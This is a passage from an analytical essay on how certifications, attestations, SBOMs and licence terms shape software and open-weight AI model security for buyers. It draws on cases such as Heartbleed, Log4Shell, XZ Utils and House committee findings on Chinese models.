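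The vendor can also pass the evaluation by claiming less. It decides which parts of the product the Security Target covers, and it may leave out features that customers use every day. It can assume that another system will handle logins, and then nobody tests them. The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory. Patel thinks this particularly affects the search for unknown flaws, because how deep that search goes depends on the evaluator's skill and remaining time. Researchers once defeated a certified device for entering PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line.

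Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, matched all 5,356 active and archived certificates against the US government's database of known software flaws. They found 362 certified products with at least one flaw, and consider this a lower bound. About 59% of the flaws became public after certification. Products that had passed more demanding evaluations tended to have somewhat less severe flaws (a correlation of −0.28, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse relation) but hardly fewer of them (−0.02). The difference in severity may reflect the kinds of product that vendors submit for stricter evaluation. The analysis leaves out smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database.

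A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When a vendor releases a security patch, a customer can install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version and its known flaw. Vendors can extend a certificate to cover minor updates, but this is slow. Janovsky and colleagues found a vendor that used such an update to fix three flaws three years after its product was certified, although all three were public before certification. A hospital that fine-tunes a certified model would face a similar choice between the certified version and the newer one after every round of training.

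### The American attestation

The US government tried a much cheaper approach. A presidential executive order of May 2021 set out secure development practices for companies that sell software to the government. Under a 2022 memorandum, M-22-18, before using a company's software, an agency was supposed to collect a signed statement that the company followed these practices. The practices came from a framework by NIST, the US standards agency. They covered how a company builds software and did not include a test of the product itself. Knowingly making a false statement to the government is a crime, but normally nobody outside the company checked whether the statement was true.

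The government-wide process dated only from 2024, and the White House budget office withdrew it on 23 January 2026. In the memorandum withdrawing it, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, the office's director, Vought (2026), called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs. It may still use the form, and may ask for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. The administration had already dropped a plan to formalize the process in federal purchasing regulations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, expects more uncertainty for vendors, who may now get a different request from each agency (*OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor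 Software Attestation Requirements*, 2026).

Some in the software industry disagreed with Vought about the burden. Lipner, who directs the industry group SAFECode, writes in its paper *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that members did not find the form especially burdensome, because any organization with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. Their main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the NIST framework.

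That is a fair defence against the charge of red tape, but it also suggests why the form may have changed little. Careful companies could sign without doing anything new, and careless ones would probably get away with signing unless a breach prompted an investigation. Vought was right that the process was unproven, though his memorandum offers no evidence that it had failed. Without measurements of vendors' security before and after, nobody can say whether some improved their practices before signing. The episode also shows how easily a buyer's demand can disappear. When this one did, vendors that had spent money to meet it lost their advantage over rivals that had not.

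### SOC 2 reports and a bank's complaint

Private companies usually rely on a SOC 2 report as evidence of a service provider's security. An accounting firm examines the provider's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The provider pays the accountant, decides which of its systems the report covers and chooses its own controls to meet the criteria, so two providers with clean reports can have quite different protection. If a control did not work, the accountant records an exception in the report, and the customer decides whether it matters.

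Customers usually add their own questionnaire. A supplier may answer hundreds of these a year, often with prewritten text. Buyers rarely test the answers, and there is little public evidence on whether SOC 2 reports or questionnaires reduce breaches.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, has more power over its suppliers than nearly any other company. It publishes minimum controls for them, most recently revised in *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (JPMorganChase, 2025). It also offers new suppliers shared guidance from the US Treasury and several financial institutions. Even so, its chief information security officer felt he had to appeal to suppliers publicly in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). He reported that incidents at suppliers over the previous three years had forced the bank to isolate some of them and spend heavily on limiting the damage. He asked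 for "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" instead of reliance on annual compliance checks.

Opet blamed the market as well as the checks. He argued that software companies compete on new features and rush them out without enough security, and that customers depend on a few large providers because most of them now sell only online services. Connecting such a service to a company's email or files can give anyone who breaks into the service access to confidential data. Opet had an interest in blaming suppliers for the bank's troubles, and his letter does not show that better evidence would have prevented any particular incident. But the admission is striking from a buyer with so much money and so many security staff. He advised refusing such connections until suppliers offer safer ones. One safer arrangement he listed is letting customers run the software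 themselves, which open-weight models already allow.

### Which requirements changed practice

These schemes can be compared only roughly, because none was an experiment and each combines several features. The most convincing improvements involve a specific technical control. Cyber Essentials requires companies to install security updates, and PCI DSS requires them to encrypt card numbers in transit. An outsider can check whether a company has done these things. Certificates for how an organization manages security seem less reliable as a guide to its controls. In DSIT's survey, 53 organizations had a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but not for Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small and the answers were self-reported, but these controls are basic precautions.

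An outside check is useful when the checker can test the product. Patel's evaluator finds the three missing cipher suites by connecting to the device rather than reading a description of it. The American attestation included no such test, and a reviewer of a self-assessment can only spot answers that are inconsistent or plainly wrong. But outside testers examine only what the vendor has put in scope, and Janovsky and colleagues' results suggest that stricter evaluation does not guarantee fewer flaws.

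The threat of losing business gets companies to take part. Contracts did more than anything else to spread Cyber Essentials, and few shops can ignore the card networks. But the threat applies only to what the buyer checks, so companies that are checked once a year prepare once a year. This is probably why so many organizations that had passed a PCI DSS assessment failed an interim check. Automatic controls held up much better than those people had to keep repeating.

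A contract that withholds payment if the hospital group's billing assistant reveals another patient's balance combines these features, provided the group's own staff try to make the assistant do so. A promise by the contractor to "follow responsible AI practices" is closer to the American attestation, because the contractor can sign it and carry on as before. Testing the assistant after each change is the sort of repeated work that PCI DSS assessors most often found undone, so the group would do better to have its software block any version that has not passed the tests than to rely on someone remembering to run them.

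This gives some support to the optimists about markets, since buyers did spread basic security controls to companies that might not have adopted them otherwise. But the sceptics are right about much of the rest, because suppliers did what buyers checked, which mostly meant producing documents when buyers checked only those.

### Whether weak schemes raise the floor

Defenders of these schemes reply that even a weak one gets neglectful companies to do the basics, and that the basics stop many attacks. Their best example is Cyber Essentials. Among certificate holders, 76% reported taking precautions beyond the five controls, and 13% of organizations that had never certified had used the published guidance. PCI DSS also supports their case, because companies that failed an interim check still had most of their controls in place.

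A certification scheme can improve security more where existing security is weak. In the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* (2025), 77% of businesses reported up-to-date malware protection, 72% had network firewalls and 68% restricted administrator rights. If those answers are right, a certificate for such controls changes little at most firms. But the answers may be too optimistic. DSIT found that uncertified organizations were about as confident in their security as certified ones, and some certificate holders told interviewers that the process had exposed gaps they had not known about. Finding such gaps is reason enough to have a simple outside check.

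The reply is weaker for firms without demanding customers. About 31% of large British businesses held a Cyber Essentials certificate in 2022–23, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. Very small firms often have no security specialist and would probably gain the most from certification, but few of them bid for the government contracts that require it. PCI DSS does reach small shops, because they all need to take card payments.

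A weak scheme can also do harm if buyers trust it too much. In DSIT's survey, 48% of certificate holders spent less time checking a potential supplier that had the certificate. That is reasonable if the buyer is worried about firewalls and updates. But a government office that sees a Common Criteria certificate and doesn't read the Security Target may rely on a feature that the laboratory never tested. Without the certificate, the office might have asked about that feature.

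## How buyers dealt with open-source software that has no seller

Open-source software is the closest precedent for open-weight models because its authors give it away. Buyers can't pressure them with fines, as a card network can with a bank, or by refusing to buy, as a government office can with a firewall maker. Companies build open-source software into most of what they sell, usually without a signed contract, and its authors offer it "as is". Serious failures in 2014, 2021 and 2024 each revealed something that buyers had not checked.

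### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library (code that other programs use) that encrypts internet traffic. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers remotely read a server's protected memory, including the private keys that kept its traffic secret. Halderman, Bailey and colleagues estimated that the flaw exposed 24–55% of popular websites that used encryption.

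Buyers had checked part of OpenSSL. US federal agencies may use cryptographic software only if it has passed validation under the FIPS 140-2 standard, and OpenSSL's cryptographic module had held a certificate since 2012. Minnoch (2014), who worked for the laboratory that had tested the module, correctly explained in *OpenSSL Heartbleed Bug and FIPS* that the Heartbleed flaw lay outside it. He acknowledged that a system using the certified module might still be vulnerable.

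The requirement had also influenced where the money went, with buyers paying for the certificate they needed and almost nothing for the software. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, wrote that the OpenSSL Foundation was, as far as anyone could tell, a consultancy for FIPS testing and little else. Donations for the code's upkeep came to about $2,000 a year, enough for roughly 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines.

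That changed after Heartbleed. The Linux Foundation started a fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which Adobe, Bloomberg, HP and other companies joined. OpenSSL was one of the first three projects it supported (Linux Foundation, 2014). *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had no full-time developers, no policy for handling vulnerabilities and almost 1,500 unresolved issues. The fund paid for two full-time developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By the end of 2016, the developers were making three times as many changes a month, had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, and had made the code much simpler. A single project cannot show whether the money or the sudden attention did more, but companies that depended on OpenSSL did make it safer by paying for work instead of asking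 for documents.

Walden also found that people reported 66 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL in the sixteen years or so before Heartbleed and 110 in the next five. The number rose because people had finally started looking for flaws. A buyer who judged software by its count of known flaws would have preferred the neglected version. The federal check also favored older software for a while. In 2016 agencies could not lawfully use the much-improved OpenSSL 1.1 because it lacked FIPS validation, according to Route Fifty's *Getting government approval of a more secure OpenSSL* (2016).

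### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free tool that Java programs use to record what they are doing. In December 2021 a flaw in it called Log4Shell became public. The flaw was easy to exploit and gave attackers a high degree of control over a system. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), written by a panel the US government had set up to study major incidents, found that the main difficulty was locating the code. Thousands of software packages contained Log4j, often nested inside several layers of other components, and its developers had no list of users. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

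The Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j, already had clear procedures for reviewing and approving code. A questionnaire about those procedures would have received good answers in 2020, even though the flaw had been in the code since 2013. Apache's developers told the board that automated security tests would not have caught it. The board thought that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have found it, but the volunteers who ran the project in 2013 did not have the resources for one.

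The companies that coped best already knew where they used Log4j. Others seem to have acted because they feared the Federal Trade Commission. The board heard anecdotally that many companies dealt with the flaw after the commission threatened to pursue those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. The commission directed that threat at companies using Log4j rather than at its developers.

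### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that many Linux systems include. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor, a hidden way in, in the package. The attacker had spent years gaining the trust of the maintainer, the person in charge of the code. In *Lessons from XZ Utils*, Cable and Black, who then worked at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credit the openness of the code for the discovery and warn that "Next time, we may not be as lucky."

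Most companies check open-source components against databases of known flaws, but the backdoor in XZ Utils was not in any database until a developer found it. Even a complete inventory of a company's software would have listed XZ Utils as an ordinary component. To see the danger, a buyer would have had to ask who maintained the package and whether that person had any help.

Cable and Black wanted every company that profits from open-source software to contribute money or developers' time to it, but there is little sign that this has happened widely. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free*, a joint statement by several foundations, says that most maintainers of critical projects still receive little or no sustained support. CyberScoop's *Open-source security is posing challenges governments can't easily solve* reports that Cable and Black have both left CISA and that many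 of the American government's efforts on open-source security have languished.

### How a software bill of materials works

After Log4Shell, the American government more strongly promoted the software bill of materials, or SBOM, which is a list of a program's components. The vendor creates it with a tool that reads the program's files and records each component's name, version and relation to the others in a standard machine-readable format, usually CycloneDX or SPDX. The customer loads the list into software that checks the entries against a database of known vulnerabilities. If the hospital group had such lists for all its purchased software, it could find every copy of Log4j with one search instead of writing to each vendor.

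The search fails if the list leaves out the component. From December 2027, the EU will require an SBOM for every digital product sold there, but the list needs to cover only top-level dependencies, the components a program uses directly. Programs often used Log4j indirectly, through another component. Vendors must show the list to the authorities on request but need not make it public, so customers who want it will still have to negotiate for it.

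ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out these rules and reports a late 2025 survey of 334 organizations. Of these, 78% had started adopting SBOMs, but only 9% had a mature process supported by automation. The figures for business in general are probably lower, because about two thirds of the organizations were large enterprises and more than 80% were companies that the EU rules directly affect. According to Aikido's *SBOMs everyone's generating them, no one's using them*, from a security company that sells SBOM tools, 39% of organizations never receive SBOMs from suppliers. ThreatCluster's *Aikido.Dev SBOM Adoption in 2026* puts the share that receive complete ones at 29%. Yet in a survey by another vendor, Sonatype, 60% of respondents said they required the businesses they work with to maintain an SBOM (BetaNews' *Supply chain worries drive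 adoption of SBOMs*). The surveys reached different companies, which may explain the difference, but some buyers may also require suppliers to keep an SBOM and never ask to see it.

Even fewer companies appear to use the lists they get. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) reports interviews with 61 people at nine companies with mature security teams, held in 2022 and 2023. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 1 on 73 tasks. The average for using SBOMs was 0.03, because one company had begun to explore it and the other eight had not started. The same companies averaged 0.97 for running automated security scanners, so they preferred to examine software themselves. *Wild SBOMs* (2025) cites a higher figure from a 2022 Linux Foundation survey, in which 40% of organizations said they were using SBOMs. Some respondents may have counted a single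 team's trial as use. The Log4j reviewers spoke to groups representing organizations that used SBOMs, and none reported finding a vulnerable copy that way.

Poor-quality SBOMs are part of the reason. In ENISA's survey, 62% of respondents named completeness as a technical challenge, and 58% found it quite or extremely challenging to match SBOM entries to known vulnerabilities. These problems may ease as the tools improve and the EU deadline approaches. Even a complete SBOM would not have revealed Heartbleed or the XZ backdoor before somebody discovered them.

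### The volunteer's objection

Buyers who want to know more than an SBOM contains tend to write to the maintainer. In *I am not a supplier*, Depierre (2022) explains why many maintainers resent this. A car maker has a supply chain because it buys parts from companies and builds relationships with them. Volunteers like Depierre put code online under licences that disclaim all warranties and liability, and companies accept those terms by using it. Depierre therefore sees no basis for rules about how volunteers should test or release their work. A company that wants promises about testing or releases can pay a fair price for them under a different licence.

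Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received one of these requests in July 2025. He recounts in *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Request* (2025) that a Fortune 500 company he had never dealt with sent him nine questions and gave him two weeks to answer. The company said it was assessing its vendors to comply with the EU's new law, and that it was using a version of curl more than two and a half years old. Most of the answers were already public. Stenberg replied that he would gladly help once the company had a support contract, and told it where to buy one.

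Other maintainers have stopped following customs that mainly benefit companies. The maintainer of libxml2, a library that much commercial and government software uses, now rejects embargoes, which keep a reported flaw secret while a project prepares a fix. *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) links the decision to how few of the organizations that use the library help sustain it.

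The objection is hard to answer as a matter of contract. It also leaves the buyer with a clear duty, since Depierre says a company that builds a product on his code is responsible for that choice. Payment might not solve the problem. In *The Hobbyist Maintainer Economic Gravity Well* (2026), Depierre complains that people who want large companies to pay maintainers have not asked whether this would help them. Stenberg told CyberScoop that grants do not always get flaws fixed faster. The workload is also growing, because AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can deal with them. Project Glasswing, which used AI to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities. By 22 May 2026 it had reported 502 of them to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

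### Who can answer for free code

Wheeler, of the Linux Foundation, uses "source" for anyone a company gets software from and "vendor" for someone who is paid and has a contract. A company that needs promises can get the same code from a vendor. Red Hat sells subscriptions that include support and security updates for its version of the Linux operating system, which consists largely of software that others wrote. It can offer this because its engineers can repair a component even if the original author has lost interest. A subscription does not guarantee that the code has no flaws, and it would not have prevented Heartbleed, but it obliges Red Hat to deliver the fix.

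Foundations offer an option that takes less work, a public list of good practices that a project can meet once for all its users. The Open Source Security Foundation has a baseline whose requirements increase with a project's maturity. Walden thought that an earlier scheme of this kind, a badge that OpenSSL earned after Heartbleed, might indicate security better than a count of flaws. In *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, Le Hors and Leist propose extending the baseline to AI projects and making its requirements depend on risk as well as maturity. Their proposal is only a starting point, and IBM publishes open models, so it would benefit if buyers trusted them more. The Log4j case shows that a project with sound procedures can still publish a dangerous flaw.

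Article 13(5) of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on third-party components, including free ones that nobody supplied commercially, so that they do not compromise the product's security. The company that wrote to Stenberg therefore cannot transfer this duty to him, even if he fills in the form. Some of the Act's provisions began to apply in September 2026, and it takes full effect in December 2027, according to *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, a guide by the law firm BCLP.

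Article 24 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Obligations of open-source software stewards*, covers organizations that support open-source projects but are not manufacturers. These stewards must adopt a policy that encourages secure development, proper handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting. Manufacturers have far more obligations under the Act. Article 25, *Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024), lets the European Commission set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or others assess a project's security. Manufacturers could then rely on one assessment instead of each sending its own questions.

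In ENISA's survey, 43% of respondents said the Act had significantly accelerated their investment in SBOM tools. It is unclear whether any of that money will reach maintainers, and Depierre mocks the idea that the Act will "magically" make companies pay them.

### Where weights differ from source code

Like Log4j, an open-weight model comes with a licence that includes no promises to the user, and its developer cannot know how many products contain it. If somebody found a serious fault in a popular model, companies would have to search their systems and question their vendors much as they did in December 2021. A model bill of materials could speed up the search, but only if vendors filled it in better than they fill in SBOMs.

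Depierre's objection has less force for open-weight models. Companies with paid staff develop many of the popular ones, so it is not unreasonable to ask them how they tested a model, even if their licences, like Depierre's, don't oblige them to answer. The EU's law may also fit models less well. It defines software, as quoted by BCLP, as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". A weights file on its own may fall outside that definition, though the same doesn't necessarily apply to a product that contains a model.

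The comparison fails mainly because models are harder to inspect and repair. Anyone with the skill could read OpenSSL's code, find the faulty lines and correct them. Google and the OpenBSD project each made their own version soon after Heartbleed without needing permission. A company can change a model's weights too, but it can't read them like code to find and correct a faulty line. If it trains the model to stop giving a bad answer, it has to test whether the fault is gone, whether a different wording brings it back, and whether the training damaged something else. Cable has argued that a thorough analysis of an open model needs the training data and source code as well as the weights, according to a summary by All Things Open. Signing a model file confirms who published it, but that would give little protection against someone who had gained the publisher's trust, as the XZ attacker had.

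Users have to install software fixes too, which is why old copies of Log4j are still in use. But a company that built a program on Log4j can usually replace the library and keep its own code. The hospital group cannot separate its changes from the developer's model in this way, because fine-tuning changed the same numbers that the developer had trained. If the developer releases a corrected model, updating the billing assistant requires the contractor to fine-tune the new model on the old patient exchanges and test the result from the beginning.

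## Whom a buyer's demands can reach

The hospital group can't count on getting a corrected model unless someone has promised it one. Whether it has such a promise depends on how it got its model.

### What a licence promises

Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Glimmer are both released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. Under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License*, the licensor provides its work "AS IS", with no warranty, including of fitness for a particular purpose. If a patient reads in Gemma's output that her insurer has paid when it hasn't, the hospital group has no warranty claim against Google. The group may change the model and sell the result, as long as it gives every recipient the licence and the original notices.

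NVIDIA's April agreement for its open models (NVIDIA, 2026) has a similar disclaimer, and it also requires a company that uses one of these models to indemnify NVIDIA against any third party's claim arising from that use. Suppose a patient follows bad advice from the billing assistant and sues both the hospital group and NVIDIA. The disclaimer may not stop her, because she never accepted the licence, but the group would have to cover NVIDIA for her claim. Buyers usually ask their suppliers for this kind of protection.

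Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, requires some commercial users to negotiate with it. Its licence for Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, lets anyone download, fine-tune and sell the model. However, a company that sells access to language models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million from all sources over any twelve months. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) gives the example of a start-up that earns $19 million a year, all from selling model access, and needs no agreement. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue might need one before its first sale of K3.

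The hospital group doesn't sell model access, so it can skip that negotiation, but its lawyers would still need to check the license. Moonshot exempts internal use, defined as use that gives outsiders neither the model nor its output. The billing assistant answers patients, so it doesn't qualify. Any commercial service with more than $20 million in monthly revenue must also display "Kimi K3" prominently to its users. A large hospital group takes in more than that, but it is debatable whether a billing assistant makes K3 part of such a service.

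These three licences do not oblige Google, NVIDIA or Moonshot to tell the group about a fault, publish a corrected version or explain how it tested the model. In two of them, Apache 2.0 and NVIDIA's agreement, the disclaimers apply unless the parties agree otherwise in writing, so a developer could sell a customer promises that are missing from its licence. NVIDIA also lets anyone who passes on its models, such as a host or a vendor, charge for support, a warranty or an indemnity, provided they take on the liability themselves.

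Without such a deal, the contractor is the only outsider the group can bind. Their contract can include an acceptance test and require the contractor to record exactly which file it started from. These terms protect the hospital's patients but give the developer no reason to change anything.

### What a host can put in a contract

Most buyers would have to rent the largest open-weight models. K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, takes up 1.56 terabytes and needs considerable computing power to run, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Many buyers would therefore need a contract with a supplier.

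That supplier may not be running the model. Tencent Tech's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* counts more than ten services offering K3 and distinguishes hosts from resellers, which forward each request to Moonshot or to another host and keep the price difference. A hospital that signs with a reseller has a contract with a company that doesn't control which version of the model answers or what happens to patients' questions on the way. So the group should first ask who operates the servers.

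A company that hosts a model for a buyer can make firm promises about what it controls, such as keeping patients' text confidential, reporting break-ins, serving one fixed version of the model and giving notice before withdrawing it. It may also offer an indemnity. Cooley notes that when a company runs the model itself, the lack of an indemnity can matter for inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory output as well as for copyright infringement.

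Renting can also add restrictions. Databricks' special terms for the Kimi models it hosts forbid customers to use the models' output to build a competing AI system, a ban that isn't in Moonshot's own licence for K3. Databricks warns that output may be inaccurate or offensive and that it doesn't intend the models to satisfy a customer's legal or regulatory obligations. It can cut off access at once if it reasonably suspects a breach. These terms add to Databricks' main customer agreement, so a hospital would have to read both to know what protection it has.

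The customer's own fine-tuned version is harder to cover. If the group uploads several thousand billing conversations for the host to train the model on, the host can still promise to keep the weights private and available. But it has much less reason to promise anything about the model's answers, since the group chose the examples. An indemnity for "the service" may or may not cover a model that the customer has altered. The group should get an answer in writing, and ask whether switching off one of the host's filters would cancel the protection.

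Hosts may also be able to reach the developer. Interconnected calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Large hosts therefore have to negotiate with Moonshot, which they wouldn't normally need to do to host an open-weight model. In August 2026 Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China's Moonshot In Talks With Microsoft, Amazon, Google Over K3 Revenue Sharing* (2026). Tencent Tech reports that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the three companies' K3 revenue and had already signed similar deals with some smaller platforms.

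A company the size of Microsoft could use such talks to ask for safety test results or early warning of faults. Tencent Tech lists open questions about how to define the shared revenue, what usage data Moonshot will receive, and how to audit the number of tokens sold, but none about the model's safety.

### What a vendor has to disclose

If the hospital group buys a finished assistant, the supplier would lose money if the group left, so the group can insist on notice of model changes, an acceptance test and an indemnity. A small vendor's indemnity may be worth little after a serious failure, but the group has more bargaining power here than on either of the other routes. To use that power well, it needs to know which model the product uses.

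In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released Composer 2 under its own name and only later disclosed that it had built the model on Kimi, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. A congressional investigation found that the origin became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Cursor's customers are programmers, who are better placed than most to notice where a model came from, and a hospital's billing staff would be unlikely to do so.

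Licences only sometimes require products to display the name of the model they use. Willison (2026) compares the licences for Kimi K2 and K3. The only condition K2's licence adds to the standard MIT licence is that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. K3's licence keeps those thresholds but exempts companies that access the model through one of Moonshot's certified partners. A small vendor selling billing assistants to hospitals would not have to name Kimi anywhere, so customers who want the model named would need to write that requirement into their own contracts.

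### What the House committees found

The investigation that examined Cursor began in April 2026, when two committees of the US House of Representatives wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb. They added DoorDash, the food delivery company, in July. The House Select Committee on China announced the results on 20 November in its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

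Airbnb told the committees that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and running costs. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none.

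The first finding was that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees say this is because a company can download weights without any commercial relationship with the developer. There may be no invoice or customer list to check.

The evidence that these models are hard to track is stronger than the evidence that companies use them widely. The committees reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the main public repository over a year. But students and hobbyists download models too, automated systems may fetch the same file many times, and a download doesn't show that a company used the model. The committees described the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive", and their Republican chairmen were arguing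 for restrictions on Chinese models. The details about Airbnb and DoorDash are more reliable because they come from the companies. They also show that a large business can count its own models if it has to, even when outsiders can't.

DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Being able to leave so easily normally gives a customer bargaining power, but the developers of those 25 families earned nothing from DoorDash and may not have known that it used their models, so they would not lose a sale if it left.

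### Tracing a model with a bill of materials

The committees' chairmen want an AI bill of materials to help buyers identify the models behind a product. For the hospital's assistant, it would name the base model, its version, its developer and its licence. It would also list the patient conversations in the training data, the contractor that did the training, and any separate filter models. Each file would have a fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, so the hospital could confirm that a downloaded copy matches the one the developer published. The CycloneDX and SPDX formats both have fields for models and datasets and can record that one component descends from another.

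But somebody has to record that descent. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes Qwen, saves the result as "BillingAssist-2" and sells it to a vendor. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new fingerprint matches none that Alibaba published. The vendor's scanning tool finds a file with an unfamiliar name and fingerprint and lists it as the contractor's own model. If researchers later discover hidden behaviour in that version of Qwen, a hospital that uses the vendor's product and searches its lists for "Qwen" will find nothing. Someone with both files could compare them and see the resemblance, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, but the customer of an online product never receives the file.

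The chairmen describe the same problem in their foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report, writing that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Their concern is China, but this can happen to models from any country. Google alone counts more than 100,000 variants of its Gemma models.

Some developers try to keep the family name on derivative models. MiniMax, another Chinese company, requires anyone who distributes a model trained with one of its own to start the new model's name with "MiniMax". That helps buyers when vendors comply, but a vendor with something to hide could ignore the rule. Apache 2.0 has no naming rule for derivative models, and the EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of the documentation that other developers must give to companies using their models. A buyer can do more with its own contract, by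 requiring the vendor to declare every parent model and to warrant that the declaration is complete. Leaving out a parent would then be a breach of contract.

### Which developers have paying customers

A developer that ignores its free users may still listen to companies that pay it for something else. Google's announcement of Gemma 4 directs users who need more computing power to Google Cloud. NVIDIA earns money from chips, and Constellation Research's *Nvidia Nemotron* describes the company's open models as a way to protect that business over the long term. IBM sells software and consulting to large companies and has obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering its open Granite models.

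Even developers with very permissive licences have paying customers. According to Huxiu, the Chinese company Zhipu still publishes a model under the MIT licence, but it raised the prices of its own hosted service by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and use of the service grew by 400%. DeepSeek likewise kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro but raised its peak-time prices by 350%. If customers of these services insisted on better resistance to hidden instructions, the developer would probably make the change in its next model. Everyone who downloaded that model would then benefit, including companies like Airbnb, even if they had never contacted the developer.

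How much influence such customers have is uncertain. The House chairmen argue that leading Chinese developers can run at heavy losses because the state supports them, and that Beijing wants to make other countries dependent on their models. If so, one dissatisfied bank may not matter much to these companies. But the higher prices and new licence fees suggest that they want the revenue. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that Chinese developers use a variety of commercial strategies and that it is uncertain whether these strategies will work in the long run.

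A developer that publishes its weights also loses feedback. According to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Meta gets no record of how its downloaded models behave or fail, so a hospital that finds a fault has to report it to Meta.

### What customers have got so far

The clearest documented case of a company responding to its users concerns a licence. Google released earlier Gemma models under its own terms, which included a list of prohibited uses. Its announcement, *Gemma 4*, attributes the move to Apache 2.0 to feedback ("You gave us feedback, and we listened"). The announcement addresses developers in general, so it doesn't show how much of the feedback came from corporate buyers.

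Meta made a similar change in August 2026. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* had required users to follow an acceptable-use policy and set extra terms for companies with very large audiences. Muse Glimmer comes with neither. Futurum Group thinks Meta was aiming at manufacturers, software vendors and integrators, who won't build a product on a model whose licence has conditions. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* also points to businesses that want control over their models. Both are analysts' interpretations, but they fit what Google said about its own change.

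NVIDIA's October 2025 licence automatically ended a user's rights if the user disabled a model's safety guardrails without putting in similar ones suited to the purpose. The April 2026 agreement drops this clause, and NVIDIA doesn't explain why. The company has since said it will adopt OpenMDW-1.1, a standard licence for AI models from the Linux Foundation, for several future model families. According to Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Releases OpenMDW-1.1, NVIDIA Announces Broad AI Model Family Adoption*, this comes at a time when organizations are looking for alternatives to restrictive terms.

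The old clause was nearly impossible for NVIDIA to enforce on downloaded copies, but it gave careful buyers some help. The hospital group could have lost its right to use the model if its contractor had stripped out the guardrails, so its lawyers had a reason to ask about them. Under the new agreement, the lawyers have to think of asking on their own.

Chinese developers have been adding conditions to their flagship models, but mostly to get a share of hosts' revenue. Alibaba put a revenue threshold on Qwen3.8-Max and left the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. MiniMax loosened its terms, going from a ban on commercial use for M2.7 to a $20 million threshold for M3. These changes affect who pays, but none adds a duty to test a model or report its faults.

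So developers do respond to the people who use their models, at least when those people want fewer obligations. I found much less evidence of customers asking for a safer model and getting one. Disclosure may be the easiest change for buyers to win. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the company already publishes training data and its training and evaluation recipes with its Nemotron models. A competitor that also sells to businesses could do the same without changing its licence.

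## What questionnaires and ISO 42001 certificates show

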